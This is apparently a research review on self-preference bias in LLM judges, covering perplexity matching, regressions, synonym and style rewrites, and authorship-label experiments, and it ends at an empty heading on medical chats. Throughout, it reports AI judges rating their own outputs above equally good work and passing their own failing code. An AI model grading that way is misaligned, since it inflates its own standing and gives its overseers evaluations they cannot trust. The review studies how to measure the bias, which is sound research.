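The simplest way to match texts on perplexity is to sort them into bins and compare the judge's own texts with others in the same bin. In pairwise comparison, researchers can bin pairs by the difference between the two answers' perplexities. Differences in log perplexity are safer than plain differences, because a text with a perplexity of 4 is twice as surprising per token as one with a perplexity of 2, while the same gap of 2 hardly matters between 20 and 22.

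A stricter method pairs texts one by one. For each text by the judge, the researcher finds the text by another author that answers the same prompt and has the closest perplexity, and keeps the pair only if the two perplexities differ by less than a set tolerance. Suppose the judge's answers have perplexities of 2.0, 2.2, 2.5 and 6.0, the other answers have 2.3, 3.9, 5.8 and 7.5, and the tolerance is 10%. The pairs are 2.2 with 2.3 and 6.0 with 5.8. The other four texts have no partner, so the researcher discards half the data.

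There appears to be no published set of perplexity-matched texts. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* comes closest in form, but it paired answers by quality score rather than perplexity. Adding a perplexity condition to that design is possible but would leave fewer usable pairs. For example, if one in three candidate pairs is close enough in quality and one in five is close enough in perplexity, only about one in fifteen will meet both conditions, assuming the two are unrelated.

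The third option is regression, which keeps all the texts and estimates how much authorship affects the verdict after controlling for perplexity. It assumes a particular relationship between perplexity and the verdict, usually that each unit increase in log perplexity has the same effect. Bins and pairs avoid that assumption but make less use of the data.

All three methods depend on overlap, the range of perplexity in which both the judge's own texts and other texts occur. If the judge's texts all lie between 1.5 and 3 and the others all lie between 4 and 9, no texts can be matched. Binning makes this obvious because no bin contains both kinds of text. A regression will still produce an estimate by extending a line into a range where one kind is missing. A study should therefore plot both distributions before matching, and report how many texts it discarded from each group and which models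 wrote them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a judge evaluates 1,000 of its own texts and 1,000 by other authors, divided into low and high perplexity. The low-perplexity group contains 80% of the judge's own texts and 30% of the others. The judge accepts 70% of low-perplexity texts and 40% of high-perplexity texts, whoever wrote them.

| | Judge's own texts accepted | Other texts accepted |
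|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | 560 of 800 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| High perplexity | 80 of 200 (40%) | 280 of 700 (40%) |
| All texts | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |

The judge accepts its own texts 15 percentage points more often than the others overall, but equally often within the low-perplexity group and within the high-perplexity group. The largest matched set has 300 low-perplexity and 200 high-perplexity texts from each side, and the judge accepts 290 of the 500 on each side, or 58%. Building this set requires discarding 500 of the judge's texts, all low-perplexity, and 500 of the others, all high-perplexity.

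These acceptance rates alone don't show that the judge is biased towards familiar text. Suppose human raters grade the same texts and also accept 70% of the low-perplexity ones and 40% of the rest. They would accept 64% of the judge's texts and 49% of the others, just as the judge did. In that case, the judge's texts were better, the difference in quality followed perplexity, and the judge's acceptance rates show no bias that needs explaining.

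If the human raters instead accepted 55% of every group, the judge would overrate its own texts by 9 percentage points and underrate the others by 6. The matched comparison would look the same in both cases because it contains only the judge's verdicts. Matching can therefore show that perplexity accounts for a gap, but a reference verdict is needed to tell whether the gap was unfair.

The two groups work perfectly here because the judge treats all low-perplexity texts alike, which real judges may not do. Suppose instead that it accepts 80% of very predictable texts and 60% of fairly predictable ones, and that the low-perplexity group contains both. If three-quarters of the judge's own texts in that group are very predictable, but only a quarter of the other texts are, it accepts 75% of its own and 65% of the others. This 10-point gap remains even though authorship doesn't affect its decisions.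 Coarse bins therefore tend to understate the importance of familiarity and leave a gap that looks like self-recognition.

### When the judge is closed

When the judge is a closed model, researchers usually have to substitute an open model's perplexity. This will reflect the predictability of general chatbot style, but not the extra predictability that the judge's own text has for the judge itself. The substitute may therefore be least accurate on the judge's own text, where accuracy matters most.

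Suppose GPT-4's answers are more predictable to GPT-4 than Claude's are, with perplexities of 2 and 4, but an open model assigns both a perplexity of 3. A researcher who measured perplexity with the open model would conclude that the answers were already matched. If GPT-4 then preferred its own answers because they were familiar, the researcher would wrongly rule out familiarity and attribute the preference to something else.

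Checking that two substitutes agree doesn't solve this. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) used two open models, GPT-2-Large and Qwen3-8B-Base, to score text from two experimental generators, MDLM and DiDi-Instruct. The two models' perplexities had a rank correlation of 0.98 across the settings tested, and both models gave DiDi-Instruct's text lower perplexity in all eight comparisons, by factors of 1.5 to 4.7. But a separate judge rated MDLM's text higher in seven of the comparisons and rated the two equally in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which may have lowered its perplexity without improving the text.

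The study wasn't about self-preference and didn't compare these perplexities with the judge's own, so DiDi-Instruct's text might have been predictable to the judge too. But even when two outside models' perplexities agree, they can be a poor guide to a judge's verdicts.

A better check would be to run the matched comparison twice on an open judge, whose real perplexities are available, using the judge's own perplexities once and the substitute's once. If the conclusion changed, there would be little reason to trust the substitute for a closed judge. Stureborg and colleagues used a substitute to study GPT-4's ratings of other models' summaries, but the published matched comparisons leave out closed judges, and nobody appears to have used a substitute to match a closed judge's own text with text by others.

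### Own and other answers on the same curve

Wataoka and colleagues made the first well-known comparison of this kind, using the Chatbot Arena data and six open judges from 2023. They sorted pairs of answers into bins by the difference in perplexity, as before, but separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For each bin, they calculated how often the judge picked answer A, which was always the judge's own answer in the first group.

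The two curves should coincide if only perplexity matters. If authorship matters as well, the judge should pick its own answers more often at the same difference in perplexity, so the curve for those answers should lie higher. The curves were close for four of the six judges, and Wataoka and colleagues conclude that perplexity influences the judges, rather than whether they wrote the answer.

How much this explains depends on how much each judge preferred its own answers to begin with. Wataoka and colleagues also report a raw score that doesn't use the human votes. It is how often the judge picked its own answer minus how often it picked the other.

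| Judge | Raw preference for own answers | Curves for own and other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 0.382 | Similar |
| Koala-13b | 0.175 | Similar |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.052 | Similar |
| oasst-pythia-12b | 0.006 | Similar |
| stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b | −0.032 | Different |
| dolly-v2-12b | −0.069 | Different |

Vicuna-7b and oasst-pythia-12b had almost no preference for their own answers, so perplexity could explain little there. The case for familiarity depends on Vicuna-13b, which picked its own answer in about 69% of pairs, and Koala-13b, which did so in about 59%. Perplexity seems to account for most of the raw preference in these two models. Wataoka and colleagues plot the comparison as curves without a formal test, so they could have missed a modest difference between the curves.

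The comparison also doesn't control for quality. If Vicuna-13b's answers were better than other models' answers at the same perplexity, a fair judge would pick them more often, and its curve for its own answers should lie above the other one. Curves that coincide would then mean that the judge was underrating its own answers or failing to detect that they were better. Plotting a separate curve of human votes for each group of pairs would settle this. Wataoka and colleagues plotted human votes against perplexity, but only for all the pairs together.

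GPT-4 had the largest raw score, 0.749, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't include it in the comparison because they didn't have its perplexities, and they didn't use a substitute.

### Self-preference among predictable texts

Pombal and colleagues ran a similar test on much newer models, using reference verdicts. For each of nine open judges, they ranked the outputs of all twelve generators by perplexity under that judge, divided them into quarters, and recalculated the overestimation ratio within each quarter. If familiarity explains self-preference, the ratio should fall to about 1.

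These are the results for the most predictable quarter and the two least predictable quarters, with 95% intervals. The first column of numbers is a plain average of the nine judges' separate ratios on all text. It is only a rough baseline because the other columns may weight the judges differently.

| Benchmark | All text | Lowest perplexity | Third quarter | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
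| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 3.00 (0 to 7.05) | 1.51 (0 to 5.49) |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 0.23 (0 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0 to 0.40) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 17.63 (0 to 44.17) | 0.00 |

Judges' own outputs rarely fall in the higher-perplexity quarters, so the ratios there range from 0 to 17.63. Pombal and colleagues call these ratios unreliable. The comparison therefore effectively covers only the lowest-perplexity quarter.

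The results there differ between benchmarks. On IFEval, the small excess disappears, as the familiarity explanation predicts. On HealthBench, there was no excess on average before matching and a very small one after. On LiveCodeBench, the judges still passed their own failing code about one and a half times as often as unrelated models' failing code of broadly similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that controlling for perplexity eliminates self-preference.

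It counts against the strongest version of that claim, but the matching is very coarse. A judge's own output is one-twelfth of the total, and the lowest-perplexity quarter is three times that size, so all of a judge's own texts could fall in the most predictable third of that quarter, with every other text in the remaining two-thirds. The judge's own code would then still be more predictable to it than the comparison code. Finer bins would show whether the 1.48 holds, though each would contain fewer texts.

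The interval from 1.10 to 2.61 also includes 1.79, so the data can't show whether matching reduced the ratio on LiveCodeBench at all. Much of the remaining excess may come from one judge, GPT-oss-120B, which had a ratio of 5.97 on all text, while the other eight judges ranged from 0.83 to 2.21. Matching on perplexity also doesn't rule out the possibility that a judge misreads a problem when writing and again when grading.

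GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, 20.2, but it is missing from the perplexity analysis because it is a closed model. So in both studies, the perplexity analysis leaves out the judge with the strongest self-preference.

### Text that judges claim as their own

Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine open judges to predict whether each output was their own. They split each judge's own outputs by whether the judge had identified them as its own, and calculated the ratio for each group.

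| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge claimed the text | Ratio when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |
| HealthBench | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |

On LiveCodeBench, when judges recognised their own code, they passed its failures nearly twice as often as they passed other models' failures, but when they didn't recognise it, they were stricter with it than with other models' code. Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain this, because code that a judge fails to recognise should usually still be fairly predictable to it, so the judge should still pass its own failures more often than other models' failures.

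But a judge may label code as its own because it rates the code as correct. Suppose a judge wrongly passes half of the failing programs from every model, including itself, so its overall ratio is 1. If it labels as its own exactly the programs it passes, it will have wrongly passed all the failing programs it labelled as its own and none of the others. The ratio would be 2 for the first group and 0 for the second, even though the judge has no self-preference.

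This could contribute to the gap between 1.88 and 0.72 even if Pombal and colleagues' judges behaved less mechanically. Applying the same split to other models' code would test it. If judges also pass more failures in other models' code when they wrongly attribute it to themselves, then either the attribution makes them lenient or the look of the code affects both the attribution and the verdict. Those explanations are less likely if the effect appears only with code the judges actually wrote.

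The two analyses were also separate, so the recognised code may simply have been more predictable. A more informative comparison would test whether the ratios still differed between recognised and unrecognised programs within a narrow range of perplexity. That requires enough of the judge's own programs of both kinds in that range, which may be hard to find.

### Regressions on language and family

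*Fairness or Fluency?* uses regression to test whether perplexity explains a different bias, its judges' tendency to favour English answers over those in other languages. Models see more English than any other language in training, so the judges might only be preferring familiar text. The judges didn't write any of the answers they compared, but the method would work equally well with authorship in place of language.

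The study uses MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. The judge sees one correct and one incorrect answer. A model asked an open question rarely replies in the wording of a multiple-choice option, so an option can have high perplexity just because its phrasing is unfamiliar.

The researchers therefore asked the judge each question without the options. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the options in the style of the judge's reply and marked the words that carried the answer. The researchers computed the masked perplexity of only those words. They also used GPT-5 to remove questions that make no sense without the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following".

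One question was about what it means to call an action intrinsically permissible. The judge's answer was "the action is morally acceptable in itself, regardless of its consequences". GPT-4.1 merged this with the correct option to produce "the action is apart from its effects, morally permissible, regardless of its consequences". The clumsy wording probably makes the marked words harder to predict. The researchers couldn't check all the rewritten answers by hand, and they warn that errors in them may make perplexity look less important and language look more important.

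They then fitted two regressions for each judge. In both, $y$ is the log of the ratio of the judge's probability of voting for the first answer to its probability of voting for the second, and $\Delta$ is the difference in log perplexity.

$$\text{perplexity only:}\quad y = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \Delta + \text{error}$$

$$\text{perplexity and language:}\quad y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta + \gamma_{\text{language}} + \text{error}$$

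The term $\gamma_{\text{language}}$ lets each pairing of English with another language have its own level of preference. If language bias were only a preference for predictable text, these terms would be zero once the regression included perplexity. The researchers compared the regressions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in $y$ that each explains. The correlations between perplexity and preference were only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity left much of the variation in preference unexplained.

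Adding language improved the fit by widely varying amounts. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the improvement was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much smaller for Chinese. The researchers conclude that perplexity can't fully explain language bias, particularly bias against languages with little training data.

They back this up with an F-test, which checks whether the improvement is larger than expected from adding irrelevant variables. With thousands of comparisons, though, a trivial improvement can pass, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the test. If 14 language terms raised $R^2$ from 0.15 to 0.16 over 10,000 comparisons, the F-statistic would be about 8.5, and anything above roughly 2.1 is significant at the 1% level.

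Perplexity is hard to compare across languages because a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may leave a common English word whole but split a Yoruba word into several pieces. The later pieces are often easy to predict once the first is known, so an average per token doesn't measure the same thing in both languages. Part of the effect that the regression attributes to language may come from this mismatch. The problem is smaller in studies of self-preference that use only one language.

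*Who Judges Matters* applied the same approach to family preference. Its family coefficient was 0.299, which gives an answer from the judge's own family a 57.4% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. After controlling for predictability, the coefficient fell to 0.116, which gives a 52.9% chance. Each additional standard deviation of advantage in predictability added 0.144, or about 3.6 percentage points. The remaining family effect is slightly smaller than the effect of a fairly ordinary difference in predictability.

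That remainder could be an effect of family unrelated to familiarity, or it could be familiarity beyond the first 400 characters, which the measure missed. Like coarse bins, a noisy or incomplete measure of perplexity leaves some familiarity uncontrolled, so its effect can be attributed to another variable.

### What matching can distort

Matched texts are often unusual. A judge's own text has high perplexity only if it is odd by that judge's standards, perhaps because it rambles or contains a mistake, while another author's text can have the same perplexity and be normal for that author. The judge's own text is then likely to be worse, and a fair judge should score it lower. Something like this may explain the HealthBench ratios of 0.23 and 0.17 in the less predictable quarters. A few strange answers with obvious faults could produce such low ratios even if the judge were not especially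 harsh on its own text.

The same problem arises at low perplexity. Other authors' texts are most likely to match a judge's typical output if they come from related models, or if the answer is so short and conventional that every model gives it. Matching on perplexity then compares the judge's text with the texts most like it. If the judge shows little preference for its own text, authorship may not matter, or the judge may be unable to tell its own text from a related model's.

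Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity did not substantially drive the apparent self-preference in their task, in which models chose story ingredients from a fixed list. The choices carried no trace of a model's writing style, but each judge had its own pattern of choosing, so its own choices should have been the most familiar to it. Self-preference was no longer significant once they controlled for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges. However, they inferred familiarity from the patterns of choice, and a short list of ingredients may give a judge much less to find familiar than a page of prose would.

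A model may rate its own text highly because that text is predictable to it. Matching on perplexity would then remove the preference along with its cause. The matched comparison therefore tests whether authorship matters for some reason other than predictability, but not whether a model gets higher scores when it grades its own work.

The second question usually matters more to someone running a leaderboard. In the version of the worked example where people accept 55% of every group, the matched gap is zero, but the judge still puts its own texts 15 points ahead of equally good texts, so the model would rise in the ranking. To estimate that advantage, researchers should control for quality but not perplexity. Matching on perplexity is useful afterwards for finding out why the advantage exists and whether replacing the judge with a closely related model would remove it.

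## Experiments that rewrite the text or change its label

Two texts with the same perplexity can still differ in length, format, accuracy and other features, and researchers can match texts only on features they have measured. They can avoid this problem by changing a single text. Suppose a judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, then gives it 7 after a researcher replaces a few words with rarer synonyms. Both versions have the same question, facts and argument, so these can't explain the lower score.

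This reasoning fails if the edit changes something else that matters. Rare synonyms raise an answer's perplexity, but they can also make it harder to read, in which case it may deserve the 7. They may also remove signs of who wrote it. Having an outside judge grade both versions helps detect a loss of quality. If the first judge takes off 1 point and the outside judge only 0.2, the other 0.8 is specific to the first judge. But that 0.8 could come from familiarity or from self-recognition, because the edit affects both.

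### Documents rewritten at different temperatures

*Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied the predictability of whole documents, but it tested search models, not judges. Such models convert a query and a document into lists of numbers and score the document's relevance by how well the two lists match. Earlier research had found that these models tend to rank machine-written documents above human-written ones with much the same content.

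The researchers asked Llama 2 to rewrite the same human-written documents, using the same instruction, at six sampling temperatures between 0 and 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, so lower temperatures produce more predictable text.

As the temperature fell, the rewrites' average perplexity fell and their average relevance scores rose. For the search model ANCE, the correlation between the two averages was below −0.8 in each of three document collections. Correlations between averages are usually much stronger than correlations across individual documents, so this is evidence of a consistent effect but not of a large one. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, though a slight advantage can change a ranking.

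To check that rewriting hadn't changed the documents' relevance, annotators compared 20 rewrites with their originals for each collection and temperature. They called the two equally relevant in 356 of 360 cases and favoured the rewrite in the other four. This is good evidence that the rewrites stayed on topic. But the annotators didn't rate clarity or style, and they didn't compare rewrites made at temperature 0 with those made at temperature 1.

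Wang and colleagues worried that even small changes in meaning could distort the result, so they also ran a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or Llama 2 wrote it. The second estimates how relevance scores vary with the predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the estimate is the difference in their mean relevance scores divided by the difference in their mean perplexities.

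$$\text{effect of perplexity} = \frac{\text{mean score of rewrites} - \text{mean score of originals}}{\text{mean perplexity of rewrites} - \text{mean perplexity of originals}}$$

If the rewrites score 0.2 higher and their perplexity is 4 lower, the estimated effect is −0.05 per unit of perplexity. The method assumes that the source of a document affects its score only through perplexity. If Llama 2 also made the documents tidier or more explicit, the estimated effect of perplexity includes any benefit from those changes.

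The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 combinations of search model and collection, and it varied a lot between collections. The researchers used the estimate from one collection to correct search scores in the others. For a search model built on BERT, an older language model, the correction changed a slight bias towards machine rewrites of scientific papers (−2.85) into a strong bias towards the human originals (29.19).

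They also propose a mathematical reason for the effect. These search models start as language models trained to fill in missing words and are then trained further for search. Under several simplifying assumptions, both kinds of training push the model's representation of a document in the same direction, so changes that make a document's words easier to predict also raise its relevance score. The proof applies to models that average a document's tokens into one list of numbers, so it doesn't cover a judge that follows grading instructions and writes a verdict.

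The search models also hadn't written any of the documents, so the experiment can't measure self-preference. Its perplexity figures came from BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, not only from those before it. The experiment does show that a neural model's score can change with a text's predictability, or something closely tied to it, while the topic stays the same. The temperature method would also work for testing an LLM judge, as long as people rated the rewrites on the same criterion as the judge.

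### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made a much smaller edit, this time to the judge's own text. Their judges compared pairs of answers to multiple-choice reading questions from QuALITY. Each answer gave an option and a short reason for choosing it, and the researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one option was right. Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't one of the judges, then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

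The researchers added four judges as a further check. When these judges' own answer was wrong, they were more likely to pick the rival's right answer after the edit than before it. The researchers also asked them which answer they had written.

| Judge | Picks the rival's right answer, before | After | Identifies its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
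| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edit works by making the judge's own text harder for it to recognise. The table only partly supports this. Mistral's verdicts changed the most, but it hardly ever identified its own answer even before the edit, and its recognition rate fell by just over one percentage point.

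The edit probably did little damage to quality, because thirty annotators made 2,500 blind comparisons of original and edited answers and showed no detectable preference. Judges' verdicts also changed much less when they graded edited pairs that other models had written than when they graded their own.

That something could still be perplexity, which Mahbub and Feng don't report. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens, two of which the judge gives a probability of 0.5 each. Replacing those two with synonyms that it gives a probability of 0.01 each raises the perplexity of the whole answer by about 22%, even if the later words remain as predictable as before. Mahbub and Feng chose this edit partly because work on detecting machine-written text shows that small changes raise a text's perplexity most under the model that wrote it. The familiarity explanation therefore predicts the same result as the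 self-recognition explanation, including the weaker effect on outside judges.

The edit can also make a judge reject its own correct answers. Across all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which Mahbub and Feng had found to be strongly biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which reran the original experiment, attributes much of the measured bias to ordinary errors.

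In a similar test on programming problems, a separate model rewrote code by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in a different style while keeping its output the same. This is a tighter control because a program can check that the code's behaviour hasn't changed. When its own code was wrong and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was right, Llama 3.3 70B picked the right code 22.7% of the time before the rewrite and 54.6% after. But it identified its own code about equally often before and after (13.6% and 14.3%), so reduced recognition doesn't explain the change. Restyling may simply have made the bug easier to spot. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably about 22 problems, and Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy didn't change against three of the six models it was compared with.

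### Giving both answers the same style

If a judge favours its own style, rewriting the rival's answer in that style should help the rival. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer and then compare the paraphrase with its own answer. To the researchers' surprise, the judges became better at identifying their own answers and more likely to favour them when those answers were wrong.

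Their explanation is that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer with the option it had already chosen for the question. It will usually identify that answer as its own, too. Agreement with an answer can therefore produce both the preference and the apparent recognition, as in Pombal and colleagues' comparison of code that judges did and didn't identify as their own.

The familiarity explanation doesn't easily account for this result, because a judge's paraphrase should be fairly predictable to that judge and so should have made the rival's answer more attractive. But there are again no perplexity figures to confirm that the paraphrase was predictable, and an argument for an option the judge considers wrong may remain surprising in any style. The paraphrase may also have weakened the argument, particularly if the judge had misunderstood the passage. The human quality check covered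 only the synonym edits, so it can't rule this out.

Mahbub and Feng then tested whether a judge favours its own answer or its own writing style when the two conflict. They paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's right option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the right option, and the two weaker ones less likely. Strong judges may respond more to their own style, but strong models also tend to write better arguments, so each group may just have been choosing the better-argued answer.

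The DBG score is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer minus the rate at which a reference panel picks it. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the score, had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair, once in an "attractive" style and once in a "humorous" one. They left DeepSeek-V3 out of the reference panel for this experiment. Across eight judges and two styles, the DBG score moved closer to zero in 14 of 16 cases. The table shows two of the judges, each compared with the other size of the same model.

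| Judge and style | Judge picks its own answer | Panel picks that answer | DBG score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 49.5% | 30.8% | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attractive | 49.8% | 42.6% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, humorous | 48.6% | 41.2% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, original | 69.7% | 67.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, attractive | 65.1% | 59.3% | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, humorous | 57.6% | 56.4% | 1.2 |

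Llama-3.1-8B picked its own answer about half the time in all three versions. Its score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 because the panel rated its answers more highly after the rewriting. DeepSeek-V3 had probably improved the weaker answers, which narrowed the quality gap without making the judge fairer. Chen and colleagues nevertheless cite the drop as an example of rewriting reducing bias.

The researchers compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) of the original and rewritten answers to check that the meaning had survived. The two sets overlapped closely, but this comparison wouldn't reveal a corrected date or a clearer explanation. The rewriting probably changed perplexity, recognisability and quality together, so even a real fall in self-preference wouldn't show which of them caused it.

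### Training a judge to recognise itself

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own news summaries when each was paired with one by another model or a person. They didn't alter the summaries. They then tested both recognition and preference on new articles. The models are now old, but the experiment remains the main source for the claim that self-recognition causes self-preference.

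As a control, they trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table gives GPT-3.5's results when its training and test articles both came from the CNN/DailyMail collection. Guessing would produce a recognition score of 0.5, and a preference score of 0.5 means the model has no preference for its own summaries.

| Training | Recognition score | Preference score |
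|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, 2 examples | 0.497 | 0.423 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.587 | 0.487 |
| Recognition, 500 examples | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Picking the more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Picking the longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Picking the summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |

Scores for self-recognition and self-preference rise and fall together. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on one news collection also became better at recognising its own summaries of articles in the other, and preferred them more strongly. The control models fit the same linear trend, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence that the correlation isn't a side effect of fine-tuning.

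The control results also suggest a simpler explanation. Every task used almost the same prompt, which showed an article and two summaries and asked for "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking it when the question changes. If GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually shorter, it would then do badly at identifying them and would also appear to prefer the other summaries. Likewise, a model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when asked which summary is better. That choice would be a habit carried over from training and would not explain why the model normally prefers one text to another.

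Llama 2's results before any training suggest the same thing. It recognised its own summaries barely better than chance (0.514 on the XSUM collection of news articles), yet its confidence that it had written a summary had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its confidence in preferring that summary. It either preferred summaries it mistook for its own or gave much the same answer to two similar questions. Panickssery and colleagues report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but their full results give Llama 2 a recognition score of 0.454 on XSUM after that much training on the same collection, which is lower than before.

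They also considered reverse causation, in which a model identifies its own summaries because they are better. If training had improved the models' writing, judges should have preferred the trained models' summaries to the original models'. Instead, judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, giving the trained models' summaries an average score of 0.46. Improved writing is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a judge could still identify the summary it prefers as its own because of that preference.

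Chen and colleagues object that the measure of preference mixes bias with quality. Panickssery and colleagues had collected some human judgements to address this. Annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, a much weaker preference than GPT-4's own. But Panickssery and colleagues agree that a proper test needs better control of quality. They describe their results as initial evidence, say that the correlation doesn't prove causation, and suggest paraphrasing as a further test. Feng, one of Panickssery's colleagues, later ran that test with Mahbub.

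### Telling the judge who wrote the text

An experiment can change the label that tells a judge who wrote a text while leaving the text the same. If familiarity with the wording were the only cause of self-preference, a false label should not change the judge's verdict.

Panickssery and colleagues added the name of the supposed author after each summary. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels, so it mostly followed the label. On CNN/DailyMail its preference barely changed (0.94 and 0.89), and Llama 2 didn't respond to the swap on either collection. The labels named particular models, so GPT-4 may have favoured summaries labelled "GPT-4" because it associated the name with good work, which an unrelated judge might do too.

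Chae and colleagues avoided this problem in August 2026 by telling judges only that a text was their own or came from "another language model". In their story-ingredient task, each of the ten models made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a set of 200. All ten then scored the 300 selections for originality, coherence and two other qualities, first without labels.

Before any adjustment, the judges ranged from Kimi K2.6, which scored its own selections 1.09 points higher on average than the others, to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored its own 0.90 points lower. Chae and colleagues fitted a regression to separate favouritism from quality.

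$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{own} + \text{judge} + \text{selector} + \text{selection} + \text{error}$$

"Own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_S$ is the bonus a judge gives its own selections. The judge term adjusts for how severe each judge is, the selector term for how good each model's selections are on average, and the selection term for how good each individual set is. For example, if every judge, including Kimi, gives Kimi's selections an extra point, the selector term accounts for that point and it doesn't count as Kimi favouring its own work.

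With all ten judges, the bonus was 0.181 points and statistically significant. It fell to 0.003 only after Chae and colleagues removed Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every selection one of two neighbouring scores. There is good reason to remove them, because if such a judge makes weak selections, it won't mark them down as other judges do, and this will appear as favouritism in the regression.

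They also kept all ten judges and let the bonus differ from judge to judge. The average was still 0.181, but the 95% interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so the experiment found no reliable preference shared by all the judges. Individual judges may still have had one, because the bonuses varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41. If the bonuses followed a bell curve, about a third of judges would mark their own work down and about a fifth would favour it by more than half a point.

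For the label test, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each judge then scored every selection under both labels. These are the average scores out of seven.

| Actual selector | Label says "your own selection" | Label says "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

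The label changed the average score by over 0.4 points, while the real selector made almost no difference. The matching largely guaranteed the selector's small effect, because the pairs contained only selections the judge already rated alike. The label's effect is much stronger evidence, since the same selection received both labels.

All ten judges gave higher scores when the text was labelled as their own. Much of the difference came from judges marking work attributed to another model below their earlier scores.

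| Judge | Raw gap without labels | Change when labelled its own | Change when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Without labels, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own selections well below the others, but its scores also differed more between the two labels than any other judge's. Its response to being told that a selection was its own therefore had little to do with how it scored the selections it had actually made.

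The effect also appeared with ordinary prose. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, rewrote them in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility by 0.12. The label seems to change what a judge expects of a text, which can lower scores as well as raise them.

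Familiarity can't explain these results, because the wording was identical under both labels. They show that a judge's scores can depend on what it is told about authorship, which matters most when a developer asks a model to review drafts that the prompt describes as its own. But in most self-preference studies, the judge gets no label and would have to infer authorship from the text. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, five times the rate expected by chance, so the selections contained clues. Chae and colleagues suggest that the clues were too weak for the judges to use when grading, but they didn't ask the judges to identify their own selections.

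## Evidence from helpfulness grading

No program can check whether advice to a patient is helpful, and the wording of the advice is part of its quality. Suppose two answers give the same correct dose of a medicine, one in its opening sentence and the other in a muddled third paragraph. The first is more helpful and probably also more predictable to the judge. If a researcher rewrites the second until its perplexity matches the first's, the rewrite will also improve it, so the judge's preference for the first would shrink whether the judge had favoured familiar text or clear text. With code, by contrast, a researcher can change a program's style and check that it still does the same thing.

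Studies of helpfulness therefore rely on a panel of models, outside judges or human raters. The three main studies below cover medical chats, doctors' questions and résumés, and only the one on medical chats measured perplexity.

### Medical chats

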